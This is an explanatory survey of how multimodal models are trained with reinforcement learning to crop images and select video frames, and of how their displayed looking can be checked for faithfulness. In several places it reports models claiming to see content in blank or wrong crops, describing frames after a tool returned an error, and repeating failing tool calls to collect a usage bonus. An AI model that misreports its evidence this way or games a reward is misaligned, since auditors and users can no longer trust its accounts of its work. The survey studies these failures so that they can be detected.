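# How multimodal models learn where to look in images and video, and how their looking can be explained and audited

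## What it means for a model to choose where to look

A vision-language model takes images or video together with text and produces text. Many models receive the whole picture once and then write their answer. Some can first get a closer view. The model specifies a region of the image, a program crops and enlarges it, and the model continues writing with the enlargement added to its input. With video, the model specifies frames or a time span.

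*Thyme* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. A user asks which street is named on a small, distant sign in a photograph. The model writes a few lines of code to crop it around the sign. A separate program runs the code and returns the crop, in which the model reads "N MICHIGAN AV 100 E".

The answer may well have come from the crop, as most people who see that exchange would assume. But the full photograph was in the model's input the whole time, and a model that has learned what famous streets look like could perhaps have named this one from its buildings. When a model displays where it looked, we still have to ask whether what it saw there produced the answer.

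### Why a model needs a second look

Language models work on tokens, which for text are words or pieces of words. For an image, a component called the vision encoder cuts the picture into small squares and turns each into a list of numbers. *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes an open model from Alibaba that uses squares 14 pixels on a side and merges each two-by-two group into one visual token, which covers 28 by 28 pixels. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the same two-by-two merging in the next generation. Anthropic's *Vision*, the developer guide for the Claude models, also gives 28 by 28 pixels per token, so an image uses ⌈width / 28⌉ × ⌈height / 28⌉ tokens.

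Suppose a photograph of 8,000 by 6,000 pixels contains a street sign 100 pixels wide. At full size, the photograph would take up 286 × 215 = 61,490 tokens. Anthropic's recent models allow 4,784 tokens per image and 2,576 pixels on the long edge, and the service normally shrinks anything larger. Under the exact rule in Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes*, this photograph shrinks to 2,212 by 1,659 pixels. The sign is then about 28 pixels wide, the width covered by a single token. The text on the Michigan Avenue sign is nineteen characters long with spaces, so on one line each character would be about a pixel and a half wide. That is too small to read, and the model can't recover the letters by reasoning over the shrunken image.

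Other current models face the same constraint. In an example from OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator*, a 6,000 by 6,000 pixel image sent to GPT-5.6 needs 35,344 patches at original detail, which is over the limit of 30,000. At the "high" setting, the service reduces it to 2,500 patches. Limits used to be far tighter. Wu and Xie (2023), who built an early system that searched an image before answering, noted in *V\** that encoders were often trained on images of 224 by 224 or 336 by 336 pixels. Their test set, V\*Bench, has 191 images averaging 2,246 by 1,582 pixels, and researchers still use it to measure whether zooming helps.

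Cropping avoids the shrinking. If the model requests a box of 800 by 600 pixels around the sign, the crop takes up 638 tokens at its original size, and the sign spans between three and four tokens instead of one. This works only if the tool crops the original file. Enlarging the crop spreads the same pixels over more tokens but adds no detail.

This kind of request is a crop-and-zoom call, and the crop it returns is an observation. OpenAI's *Thinking with images* (2025) announced this ability for its o3 and o4-mini models, and the phrase has remained in use. *Thinking with Images for Multimodal Reasoning* (Su, Xia and colleagues, 2025) contrasts it with "thinking about images", where the model encodes the picture once, losing detail, and then works only in text.

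Video adds a second way to lose detail, because the token budget has to cover time as well as space. Ten minutes at 30 frames per second is 18,000 frames. A system that samples one frame every two seconds keeps 300, and an event that lasts one second can fall between two of them. Qwen2.5-VL also merges every two consecutive frames as it encodes them, according to *TimeLens* (2025), a study of how models locate moments in video. If each frame measures 448 by 448 pixels, the 300 sampled frames become 150 merged steps of 256 tokens each, or 38,400 tokens. Sampling more densely requires smaller frames or more tokens. Requesting more frames from one short stretch of video is like cropping an image to see one region in more detail.

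### What an attention weight is

Once the image is a row of tokens, the model processes it together with the question in a stack of transformer layers. In each layer every token gathers information from other tokens, and an attention weight is the share that one token gives to another in that mixing. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, defines the calculation. Each token gets a query vector *q*, a key vector *k* and a value vector *v*. The weight that token *i* gives to token *j* is

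$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_k})}$$

where *d<sub>k</sub>* is the length of the key vectors and the sum runs over every token that *i* may attend to. This function, the softmax, makes the weights positive and makes them add up to 1. If three tokens have scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Token *i* then receives the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight.

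Many explanation methods start from these weights, but they can be misleading as a map of what the model is looking at. A weight leaves out the size of the value vector it multiplies, so a smaller weight can contribute more than a larger one. A weight of 0.67 on a vector of length 0.1 contributes 0.067, while a weight of 0.09 on a vector of length 5 contributes 0.45. A transformer also computes a separate set of weights in each of its many layers, and several sets in parallel within a layer (the "heads"), so drawing a single map requires choosing which of them to average or leave out. After a few layers, the token at the position of the sign also contains information from the sign's surroundings. Researchers have long disagreed about whether attention can serve as an explanation at all.

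### Three meanings of "where the model looked"

A rollout is one complete attempt at a question, including the reasoning, tool calls, observations and answer. People use "where the model looked" to refer to three different facts about a rollout.

- The requested region is the box or the frames that the model named. The log of the rollout records it, so anyone can check it.
- The attended tokens are the ones that received large attention weights. Finding them takes access to the model's internals and a choice of layers and heads.
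- The evidence behind the answer is whatever part of the input the answer depends on. Change that part, and the answer changes or becomes less likely. No log records this. Somebody has to run an experiment.

Suppose the model has cropped the street sign and answered "Michigan Avenue". If it recognised the buildings in the full photograph, its evidence is the skyline rather than the region it requested, and replacing the crop with a black rectangle would not change the answer. Attention could be concentrated on either region, and the answer's tokens might give most of their weight to the crop even though its value vectors add almost nothing to the result. The box might also miss the sign by a few hundred pixels and return a lamp post, and the model might still answer correctly by reading the street's name on a bus, in a region it never requested.

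The model may also read the sign and recognise the buildings, when either would be enough to answer. Removing only the crop would then change nothing. An unchanged answer therefore shows that the model could answer without the crop, but not that it ignored the crop.

These mismatches occur in real systems. In *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked three crop-and-zoom models a question whose correct answer was Mickey Mouse, and all three got it right. When they replaced the returned crop with a random one or a black image, two of the models, PixelReasoner and DeepEyes, still wrote that the target was visible in it. The third, CodeV, requested the correct area, wrote that the target was not there, and reached the right answer after more zooming. In *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025)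 replaced crops with wrong regions across a whole benchmark and found that accuracy hardly changed.

### How a model learns where to look

A policy is a rule that gives a probability to each possible next action. For a language model the actions are tokens, so the model is the policy. When the model can request crops or frames, its looking policy is the part of its behaviour that picks the next region or frame. This doesn't require a separate module, because the coordinates of a box are also tokens, and the model learns to write them as it learns to write any others.

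Much of that learning now happens through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a question, a program gives the attempt a score called the reward, and training makes the tokens of good attempts more likely. An outcome reward depends on the final answer, and sometimes on format or tool use, but not on the quality of each observation. The advantage measures how much better or worse an attempt did than a baseline, and sets the direction and strength of the update.

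Older methods trained a second large network to predict the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper about mathematical reasoning in text, introduced a cheaper way called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The model produces a group of *G* rollouts for the same question, and the group supplies the baseline:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

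The update then maximises, averaged over all the tokens that the model wrote,

$$\min\left(\rho A_i,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\right) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

Here ρ is the token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that produced the rollout. Clipping removes the incentive to push this ratio far from 1 in a single update, and the last term penalizes drifting from a reference model. With an outcome reward, every token in a rollout gets the same *A<sub>i</sub>*, so the update pushes the probabilities of the box coordinates, the remark about what the crop shows and the final answer all up or all down.

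Take four rollouts on the street-sign question, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| Rollout | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Crops the sign, reads it, answers correctly | 1 | +1 |
| Crops the sign, ignores the crop, answers correctly from the buildings | 1 | +1 |
| Crops the sign, misreads it, answers wrongly | 0 | −1 |
| Makes no crop, guesses wrongly | 0 | −1 |

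The mean is 0.5. The standard deviation is also 0.5 if we divide by *G*, as *Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* (2026) does when it applies GRPO to video questions. (Dividing by *G* − 1 gives advantages of ±0.87, but the argument is the same.) The rollout that ignored its crop gets the same credit as the one that read it. Conversely, a well-placed crop loses credit because the model misread it.

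Over thousands of questions some of this noise cancels out, and whether training favours reading the crop depends on the questions. Suppose half the rollouts in a large group read the crop and half ignore it. On a hard question, where rollouts that read it are right 90% of the time and the others 30%, their average advantages are about +0.6 and −0.6, so training favours reading. On a question where both are right 90% of the time, both average zero and training favours neither. Zhao and colleagues suspect that models learn to ignore crops because they can answer too many training questions without zooming. Liu and colleagues attribute the problem to the reward, which in the systems they studied encourages the presence of crops regardless of whether they are correct or sufficient. The two explanations are compatible, and a reward of this kind would make the problem worse on the easy questions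 that Zhao and colleagues describe.

*DeepSeekMath* also describes process supervision, which rewards each reasoning step separately. This could in principle distinguish an answer based on a good crop from a lucky guess, if there is a reliable way to judge each step.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

A displayed crop serves as an explanation even if nobody intended it as one. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausible explanations, which convince a person, from faithful ones, which match what actually produced the output. People often conflate the two. A tidy crop of a street sign next to the right street name is very plausible, but that doesn't show that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, giving the example of a judge who trusts a convincing but unfaithful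 account of why a model predicted that a defendant would reoffend.

Two of their recommendations matter a great deal for images. The first is not to test faithfulness by asking people to judge explanations. People can judge only how plausible an explanation is, since anyone who could see what the model was doing would not need the explanation. The second is not to test faithfulness against human-made labels. A high overlap between the model's box and an annotator's box shows that the model can find the sign, but not that it used the sign. They also argue that nobody should expect perfect faithfulness, and that it is more useful to ask how faithful an explanation is, for which models and on which inputs.

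Researchers measure different things when they test crop-and-zoom models for faithfulness, so a faithfulness score means little unless one knows which test produced it. Zhao and colleagues call a model faithful if its text agrees with what the crop contains. A model that zooms into the wrong place and correctly reports that the sign it was asked about is not in the crop therefore passes. Liu and colleagues require that the crops influence the answer and contain enough information to answer correctly on their own, so that model fails. A model that describes its crop perfectly but takes its answer from the full photograph would also pass the first test and fail the second.

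The available evidence comes in six kinds. Several use an intervention, which means deliberately changing an input, an observation or an internal connection to see whether the output changes.

- Researchers score a model with and without the zoom tool, which shows whether zooming helps on average but says little about any single answer.
- They replace the crop or the frames that the model requested, the most direct check on whether the answer depends on them.
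- They retrain the model with different questions or rewards, to see whether it begins to use what it requests.
- They compute an attribution map, a score for each image patch or frame that is meant to show how much it contributed to the output. Many such maps start from attention weights.
- They apply an attention knockout, which stops chosen tokens from attending to other chosen tokens in chosen layers.
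- They compare the places a model selects with the places where people's eyes rest. A close match makes the model's choices look sensible to us, but on Jacovi and Goldberg's terms it is evidence of plausibility only.

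## Training models to choose image regions

Networks were learning where to look about a decade before chatbots could crop photographs. *Recurrent Models of Visual Attention* (Mnih et al., 2014) introduced a network that received an image as a series of glimpses. Each glimpse was a few square patches centred on the same point, the smallest sharp and the larger ones coarser, so the network never received the whole image at full sharpness. The network was recurrent, meaning that it carried a running summary from one step to the next. At each step, it added the latest glimpse to this summary and produced the next location. After a fixed number of glimpses, it classified the image.

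Neural networks usually learn by backpropagation, which works out how a small change in each internal number would change the error. That works for the part that classifies. It fails for the part that picks a location, because the network draws the coordinates at random from a distribution, a program cuts out the patch, and no gradient passes back through those two steps. Mnih and colleagues used a policy gradient instead. The network tries some locations ℓ<sub>t</sub>, receives a reward *R* of 1 if it classifies the image correctly and 0 if not, and changes its parameters θ in the direction

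$$\sum_t (R - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\ell_t \mid h_t)$$

where *h<sub>t</sub>* is the running summary and *b* is a baseline. Locations from attempts that beat the baseline become more likely. GRPO works on the same principle and shares its weakness: every glimpse in a successful attempt gets the same push, including any that landed on empty background.

Later systems that searched images for a language model mostly relied on external detectors or scripted steps, typically for a single round of search (*InSight-doc*, 2026). In April 2025, OpenAI's o3 made a different approach widely known by cropping and zooming in on images during its own reasoning. Other researchers quickly turned to the idea, according to *InSight-o3* (2025). *DeepEyes* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) notes that OpenAI did not disclose the inner mechanism, so the training details below come from open models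 that researchers built to do something similar.

### One rollout, step by step

*Pixel Reasoner* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes a complete rollout from the model of the same name. The model is shown a large infographic about the Marvel films and asked in which movie Tony Stark creates an armour to save his life.

1. The model receives the infographic, the question and an instruction that describes the available tools.
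2. It writes a short description of the infographic and then a tool call with the box [225, 100, 675, 300]. The numbers give the left, top, right and bottom edges, so the box is 450 units wide and 200 high. The call also contains the number 1, which refers to the original image.
3. A program outside the model cuts out the box. The vision encoder turns the crop into tokens, which go into the model's context after everything it has written so far.
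4. The model writes that this crop shows only the title and the beginning of the infographic. It requests a second box, [1012, 300, 1387, 600].
5. The second crop covers the section on Iron Man. The model copies out a sentence about Tony Stark creating an armour to save his life, and answers "Iron Man".

In training, the coordinates of both boxes would get the same credit for the correct answer, even though the first box missed.

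As with the Michigan Avenue sign, the answer may not have come from the crop, because the model's training text presumably mentions Iron Man many times.

### Why models stop zooming

Describing a visual tool to a model and rewarding correct answers through reinforcement learning may not be enough to teach the model to use the tool. Su and colleagues found that, at the start of such training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B used a visual tool in 20.2% of its rollouts. Of those rollouts, 40.6% had a tool error and 36.2% ended in a wrong answer, which leaves 23.2% correct. Rollouts without a tool were correct 49.5% of the time.

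On a single question with those rates, a large GRPO group would have a mean reward of about 0.44. The average advantage would be about −0.42 for rollouts that used a tool and +0.11 for the rest. Training would then make tool calls less likely before the model had learned to aim them. In Su and colleagues' runs from this starting point, tool use did fall to zero. They call this a "learning trap". Like Zhao and colleagues, they also blame questions that a model can answer without looking more closely.

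Helm and Gurevych (2026), in *Learning to Zoom Efficiently with a Contrastive Curriculum*, describe the trap as a problem of order. Within a rollout, the model decides whether to zoom before it decides where. For learning, the reverse order makes more sense, with the model learning to use the tool well before it learns when the tool is worth using, but a reward for the final answer can't separate these two skills.

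Demonstrations help a model learn to use tools, but it may still stop using them during reinforcement learning. Su and colleagues first trained their model on worked examples, and it used tools in about 55% of rollouts when reinforcement learning began. When they rewarded only correctness, that share fell to zero within 240 training steps. Helm and Gurevych later continued training the same demonstration-taught model on harder questions. It used the tool in 60 to 90% of rollouts for roughly the first third of training, then almost stopped using it.

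### Three recipes

DeepEyes, Pixel Reasoner and Mini-o3 (Lai et al., 2025) all start from Qwen2.5-VL-7B but address this problem differently. Of the zooming models compared in *LogT* (2026), only DeepEyes is trained without demonstrations.

| | DeepEyes | Pixel Reasoner | Mini-o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations first | None | 7,500 traces | Extensive |
| Questions for reinforcement learning | 47,000 | 15,000 | VisualProbe training set |
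| Bonus for using the tool | Only with a correct answer | When few rollouts use it, whether or not the answer is correct | None |
| Number of looks | Up to 6 | Small penalty for each after the first | Up to 6 in training, more in use |

Researchers compare such models mainly on three benchmarks of large images with small targets. V\*Bench asks about a detail of one object or the spatial relation between two. HR-Bench has 4K and 8K versions, with questions about either one object or several. Questions about several objects are much harder. On the 4K version, Zheng and colleagues found that the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 85.2% on single-object questions and 52.2% on the others. VisualProbe, from the Mini-o3 team, has both a training set and a test set. Of the existing benchmarks that Helm and Gurevych surveyed, only V\*Bench marks where the relevant objects are. On most of the others, researchers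 cannot automatically check whether a crop hit its target.

**DeepEyes** depends on how its training questions are selected. Zheng and colleagues removed those that the untrained model always or never got right. Of the questions about small details, they kept only those the model could answer when given the correct region. Cropping is therefore likely to help whenever the model happens to choose the right region. Filtering the questions about small details this way raised the final score on HR-Bench 4K from 68.9% to 74.1%.

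The reward is the sum of a term for a correct answer, a term for format, and a bonus if the answer is correct and the model has cropped at least once. Without the filtering, at the success rates that Su and colleagues measured, such a bonus would have to be about 13% larger than the reward for a correct answer before cropping earned as much reward on average as not cropping.

Zheng and colleagues also trained a version with no bonus for cropping. It soon stopped cropping and scored 53.4% on HR-Bench 4K, far below the untrained model's 68.8%, so something besides the loss of cropping probably went wrong in that run. A more informative comparison is with a version that received the bonus for every crop, whether or not its answer was correct. That version scored 72.1% on HR-Bench 4K and 87.4% on V\*Bench, against 75.1% and 90.1% for the version with the conditional bonus. The gap on V\*Bench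 is about five questions out of 191. When Zhao and colleagues repeated the training with the released code, their model scored 85.5% on V\*Bench, so a difference of a few points between recipes may not mean much.

DeepEyes cropped frequently between training steps 20 and 45, then less often, while the overlap between its boxes and the annotated ones stayed high. The model clearly learned to locate the relevant regions, but it may not have learned to rely on what the crops showed, because the bonus is the same for any crop in a rollout with a correct answer.

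**Pixel Reasoner** is first trained on demonstrations. Su and colleagues initially asked GPT-4o to produce them, but some contained a faulty tool call followed by a correct answer that didn't depend on it. Training on these would have taught the model to ignore its crops, so they assembled the traces from a template instead: a description of the whole image, a crop of the annotated region, a description of that region, and the answer. In 70% of the image traces, they also inserted a wrong or overly large crop before the right one so that the model would learn to recover. They excluded the wrong tool calls from the training update so that the model would not learn to make them.

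The reinforcement learning stage then adds two terms to the reward *r* for a correct answer:

$$r' = r + 0.5\,\max(0.3 - p,\; 0)\cdot u + 0.05\,\min(1 - n,\; 0)$$

Here *p* is the share of rollouts on the question that used a visual tool, *u* is 1 if this rollout used one and 0 otherwise, and *n* is the number of times it used one. The model produces eight rollouts per question. If only one uses a tool, *p* is 0.125 and that rollout gains 0.0875. If two do, each gains 0.025. If three or more do, there is no bonus. Each tool use after the first lowers the rollout's reward by 0.05, so the Iron Man rollout would have lost 0.05 for its second crop.

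Unlike the DeepEyes bonus, this one doesn't depend on a correct answer. When Su and colleagues trained a version without the recovery examples, its tool calls failed more and more often, but it kept making them and collecting the bonus while getting its answers by reasoning in text. In a video rollout they print from a model in the learning trap, the tool returned an error message and no frames, but the model continued with "The cropped video frames show the person continuing to prepare the salad".

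The full recipe reached 84.3% on V\*Bench, compared with 81.1% without the bonus, 79.0% after demonstrations alone and 70.4% for the untrained model.

**Mini-o3** is rewarded for accuracy alone, with no bonus for tool use. It also uses over-turn masking, which *InSight-o3* describes as a way to encourage more rounds of interaction. A rollout that reaches the turn limit has no answer and would normally count as a failure, which discourages long searches. Masking leaves these rollouts out of the update. Mini-o3 trains with at most six tool uses but benefits from more at test time. It is unclear why it keeps using tools when Pixel Reasoner, which was taught to zoom through demonstrations, stopped zooming under a very similar regime. The most likely explanation is that Mini-o3 had more extensive demonstrations, but I know of no experiment that isolates their effect.

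### A reward for crops that change the text

Helm and Gurevych wanted to do without demonstrations and without annotated regions. Their method takes a rollout with a correct answer and assumes that its crop was reasonable. A program then picks a decoy box nearby. The model doesn't write anything new. It only recalculates how probable its own text after the crop would have been if the decoy had come back instead. For each token, the reward is

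$$\log \frac{2P}{P + P'}$$

where *P* is the token's probability given the real crop and *P′* its probability given the decoy. If the word "red" has a probability of 0.8 after the real crop and 0.2 after the decoy, it contributes log 1.6, or about 0.47. If the crop makes no difference, it contributes 0. The method limits each token's contribution, adds them up, squeezes the sum into the range from −1 to 1, and pays a multiple of the result on top of the reward for the correct answer.

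This reward comes closer to rewarding a model for using what it sees than any bonus for tool use alone. But it still covers all the text after the crop, so a model could earn it by describing the crop in detail and then take its answer from the full image.

The method can also reward other shortcuts. When the decoys were always easy to tell apart from the real crop, the reward favoured longer text after the crop and text that repeated what came before it. Helm and Gurevych therefore use a curriculum that begins with decoys that don't overlap the real box and moves them closer as training proceeds. With two other base models, InternVL3.5 and Gemma 4, they found that the text depended on the digits of the box coordinates rather than on the picture inside the box, so they had to keep the written coordinates fixed and swap only the image. Tests that replace a model's crops could have the same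 problem if the coordinates change along with the image.

After further training on VisualProbe, their model averaged 77.1% over four benchmarks with a single crop per question, against 75.9% for Mini-o3 in their own evaluation. A model trained with a plain DeepEyes-style bonus, followed by the same further training, also reached 75.9%. On a test they built, in which the model has to find the only muffin in a grid of chihuahuas, it scored 74.4% and their model scored 67.4%. There is strong evidence for rewarding tool use in some form, but less for this particular reward.

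Because the target locations in their grids are known, they could also test what makes a crop useful. Across eight models, accuracy on questions about a single cell had a correlation of 0.93 with recall, the share of the target that lies inside the crop. Its correlation with precision, the share of the crop that the target fills, was only 0.43, so a loose box around the whole target is better than a tight one that cuts part of it off.

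### Changing attention instead of requesting a crop

Every crop adds tokens to the context. Ebouky, Carrino and colleagues (2026), in *GazeVLM*, avoid this by having the model look again at tokens it already has. Their model writes a "look" block containing the name of a target, a box and an observation. During training, the block also changes the model's attention. For an image token at distance *D* from the box, a program adds

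$$-4\,\frac{D^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

to the score that goes into the softmax, where σ sets how fast the effect grows with distance. Tokens inside the box are unaffected. At a distance of σ, a token's weight before normalization shrinks to about 14% of what it was, and at 2σ to about 0.03%. When the block ends, the model can attend to the whole image again.

Ebouky and colleagues switched this suppression off after training and checked whether attention still followed the box. They found that training had tied attention to the boxes, though loosely. The overlap (intersection over union) between the image tokens that received the most attention and those inside the box was 0.36 for GazeVLM, compared with 0.13 for the base model reading the same text. With the suppression switched back on, it was 0.44.

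They also prevented the model from writing look blocks. Accuracy fell from 82% to 76% on 100 questions from HR-Bench 4K, and from 76% to 71% on 100 from the 8K version, differences of only six and five questions. Removing a block also removes the observation written in it, so the drop could come from losing either that text or the look itself.

On HR-Bench 4K, GazeVLM produces an average of 266 tokens per question, while DeepEyes produces 1,325. GazeVLM also scores higher, 83.4% against 75.1%, but these scores don't fairly compare looking with cropping, because GazeVLM builds on the newer Qwen3-VL-4B, which scores 79.5% with no extra training. A better comparison is with a version of GazeVLM trained on the same data without the suppression, which scores 79.0%.

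Ebouky and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't recover details the encoder has lost, as with the tiny targets in V\*Bench. They also warn that in high-stakes settings people should treat look blocks as "an auditable reasoning aid rather than a certified attestation". Their warning seems right to me, given an overlap of 0.36.

### A robot that sees only the crop

GazeVLM gains accuracy without any new pixels, which suggests that part of the benefit of looking closer comes from excluding the rest of the image. A robotics experiment supports this more directly. In *Attention from Action, for Action*, Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built Seeker, a model that chooses crops for a robot arm. Seeker, which is not a vision-language model, learns from demonstrations by predicting the robot's next actions, without labels for the right regions. A program draws the crop around the patches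 Seeker attends to most, and a separate control network receives that crop instead of the full view from the fixed camera.

On six simulated tasks, with 100 demonstrations each, the arm succeeded 62.6% of the time with Seeker's crops, 42.6% with crops placed by fixed rules about the gripper's movement, and 32.5% with full images. Zhuang and colleagues then took Seeker's crops from an image already shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, so that cropping could add no detail, and the arm still succeeded 61.2% of the time. When they instead gave the control network the full image and the location of the box, success dropped to 39.4%.

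For this robot, most of the gain came from removing the surroundings. The same may not be true of crop-and-zoom models, which keep the full image in their input and need the extra pixels to read small text. But a higher score after zooming doesn't by itself show that the model received new visual information.

### What a logged box tells an auditor

With the original image, the log of requests and the tool's code, an auditor can reproduce every crop. The auditor can then check whether the tool returned a picture at all, which would expose the problem in the salad rollout. The auditor can also check whether the box covered the object in question and whether the model's description fits the crop. Helm and Gurevych's results suggest being stricter about whether the box covers the object than about how tightly it fits.

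The number of boxes is a poor measure of how carefully a model examined an image. Pixel Reasoner uses its tool on 78.5% of V\*Bench questions, but its training rewarded tool use. A missing box doesn't mean that the model overlooked a region either, since the full image was in its input throughout. Seeker's boxes are more informative in this respect, because its control network receives only the boxed part of the fixed camera's view. The rest of that view can affect the robot's movement only by influencing which box is chosen, though a second camera on the arm still supplies an uncropped view. An auditor should therefore check what else the model could see before drawing conclusions from its boxes.

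A crop that determines the answer may still show the wrong part of the image. Zheng and colleagues describe a DeepEyes rollout in which the model was asked about the colour of an awning. It first identified the awning as green and zoomed in to check. On the second zoom, its box drifted off the awning and onto something blue, and the model switched to an incorrect answer. This is one of the few published rollouts in which the crop seems to have decided the answer. An auditor who compared the last crop with the answer, without checking whether the crop showed the awning, would have found nothing wrong.

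## Training models to choose video frames

Most video models receive frames taken at equal intervals, a procedure called uniform sampling. Thirty-two such frames from a one-hour video are about 112 seconds apart, so a five-second event has roughly a 4% chance of containing one. With 64 frames, the chance is about 9%. Being certain to catch the event would require a frame every five seconds, or 720 in all. At 448 by 448 pixels, with frames merged in pairs, those would take up 92,160 tokens.

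Extra frames also take time to process. In *VideoBrain*, Zou, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-8B on LVBench, a benchmark of videos 30 to 140 minutes long. Going from 32 to 256 evenly spaced frames raised accuracy from 32.3% to 40.4%, but also raised response time from 5 to 90 seconds.

The alternative is to use few frames but choose them better. A fixed rule can do this, as can a trained selector or the answering model itself as it reasons.

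### Fixed rules

The most obvious way to choose frames is to score how well each one matches the question and keep the best. Encoders trained on pictures paired with text, such as CLIP, BLIP and SigLIP, compute the scores. But an hour of video at 30 frames per second has 108,000 frames, and scoring them all is slow.

*FOCUS* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) avoids most of that work by exploiting the similarity of neighbouring frames. On two benchmarks, the typical correlation between the scores of two frames stayed above 0.5 when they were up to about five seconds apart. Scoring a few frames from a short clip therefore gives a good indication of how the rest would score.

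FOCUS treats each clip like a slot machine with an unknown payout, a problem that statisticians call a multi-armed bandit. To "pull" a clip, a program draws a random frame from it and scores the frame. After a few pulls of every clip, it ranks the clips by

$$\hat\mu + \sqrt{\frac{2\hat\sigma^2 \ln n}{N}} + \frac{3 \ln n}{N}$$

where μ̂ and σ̂² are the mean and variance of the clip's scores, *N* is the number of times the program has pulled that clip, and *n* is the total number of pulls. At this point every clip has had the same number of pulls, so the last term is the same for all of them and only the middle one can change the order.

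Suppose FOCUS has sampled each of 100 clips twice. Ignoring the term that is the same for every clip, one with a mean of 0.5 and no variance stays at 0.5, while one with a mean of 0.4 and a variance of 0.09 rises to about 1.09. The second clip is worth a closer look because it could contain a brief relevant moment among irrelevant frames. FOCUS samples the leading clips again, keeps those with the highest plain means, and draws the final frames from them, favouring high-scoring frames.

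With LLaVA-Video-7B answering from 64 frames, FOCUS reached 63.5% on LongVideoBench, compared with 58.9% for uniform sampling, and it scored only 1.6% of the frames to select them. The gap was much wider on videos longer than 20 minutes, at 63.7% against 51.8%. On Video-MME, another benchmark with videos of up to an hour, the gap was only one point, at 65.4% against 64.4%. Zhu and colleagues explain that LongVideoBench questions tend to be about specific scenes, while more of the Video-MME questions are about the video as a whole.

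They also tested simply keeping the 64 frames that best match the question, from candidates sampled once per second. This scored 62.3% on LongVideoBench and 62.9% on Video-MME. The Video-MME score is worse than when frames are chosen without using the question, probably in part because the best matches often come from the same scene and show nearly the same thing.

Huang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Greedy Frame Selection for Long-Video Understanding*, address this redundancy directly. Their method picks a set *S* of at most *K* frames that makes the following as large as possible:

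$$F(S) = \alpha \sum_{i \in S} r_i + \frac{\beta}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \left(1 + \max_{i \in S} s_{ji}\right)$$

The first sum measures relevance, where *r<sub>i</sub>* is the SigLIP similarity between frame *i* and the question, with negative values set to zero. The second sum measures coverage, which is high when every candidate frame has a closely similar frame in the chosen set. Here *s<sub>ji</sub>* is the visual similarity between frames *j* and *i* according to DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without text, and *N* is now the number of candidate frames. An empty set scores zero.

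Trying every possible set would take far too long, so the method greedily adds whichever frame increases *F* the most at each step. This is guaranteed to reach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value of *F*. The proof relies on the facts that adding a frame never lowers *F*, and that a frame raises *F* by no more when added to a large set than when added to a smaller set contained in it.

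Adding all *K* frames of the best set would close the gap between the current value and the best possible one, so at least one of those frames must close at least 1/*K* of the gap by itself. The greedy choice does at least as well, so each step leaves at most 1 − 1/*K* of the gap. After *K* steps, at most (1 − 1/*K*)<sup>*K*</sup> of the original gap is left, which is always less than 1/e. With eight frames, the guarantee is slightly better, about 66%.

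The guarantee applies only to the value of *F*, and a high value may not produce a correct answer. Huang, Ji and colleagues tested four settings of α and β, ranging from relevance alone to coverage alone, on Qwen2-VL and Qwen3-VL. Settings that combined relevance and coverage did better than uniform sampling with the same number of frames, especially when that number was small. No setting was best for every type of question. A small classifier that chose a setting from the question's text alone did better on held-out questions than any fixed setting.

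### Selectors trained on another model's answers

A match score depends on how an encoder compares pictures with text, so a high-scoring frame may not help answer a particular question. A selector can instead be trained on how its choices affect an answering model, whose parameters stay fixed.

In *K-frames* (Yao, Yun and colleagues, 2025), the selector is a small vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B. It receives 256 evenly spaced frames and writes a list of time intervals. Each interval has a short written reason and a priority tag, which is P1 for clips that answer the question directly and P2 for clips that offer strong support. A program then takes the required number of frames from those intervals, sometimes adding a few from the rest of the video.

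The selector first learns from clips that Gemini 2.5 Pro rated for relevance. It then goes through a form of GRPO, in which the reward comes from the probabilities that the answering model gives to the options of a multiple-choice question:

$$\tanh\left(\frac{1}{\tau} \ln \frac{p(\text{correct})}{\text{mean } p(\text{incorrect})}\right)$$

With τ = 1 and four options, a set of frames scores 0.96 if it gives the correct option a probability of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each, and zero if it leaves all four equally likely.

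On Video-MME with eight frames, K-frames raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 53.0% to 57.4%. On MLVU, which has videos from three minutes to two hours long, accuracy rose from 53.9% to 60.4%. The largest gain, from 58.6% with uniform sampling to 77.5% with K-frames, came on MLVU's needle test, which hides a short clip inside a longer unrelated video. Most of the improvement came from supervised training rather than reinforcement learning. With 32 frames on MLVU, uniform sampling scored 61.7%, the selector scored 64.5% after supervised training alone, and it scored 65.9% after reinforcement learning was added.

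Chang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *From Label Priors to Task Evidence*, use a much lighter selector that gives every candidate frame a score *s*. During training it draws frames one at a time without replacement, with probability

$$q(z) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\exp(s_{z_k})}{\sum_{j \in U_k} \exp(s_j)}$$

where *z<sub>k</sub>* is the *k*-th frame drawn and *U<sub>k</sub>* is the set of frames still available at that step. For three frames with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the chance of drawing the top frame first is 0.67. The chance of drawing the middle one next is 0.73, so that ordered pair has a probability of 0.49.

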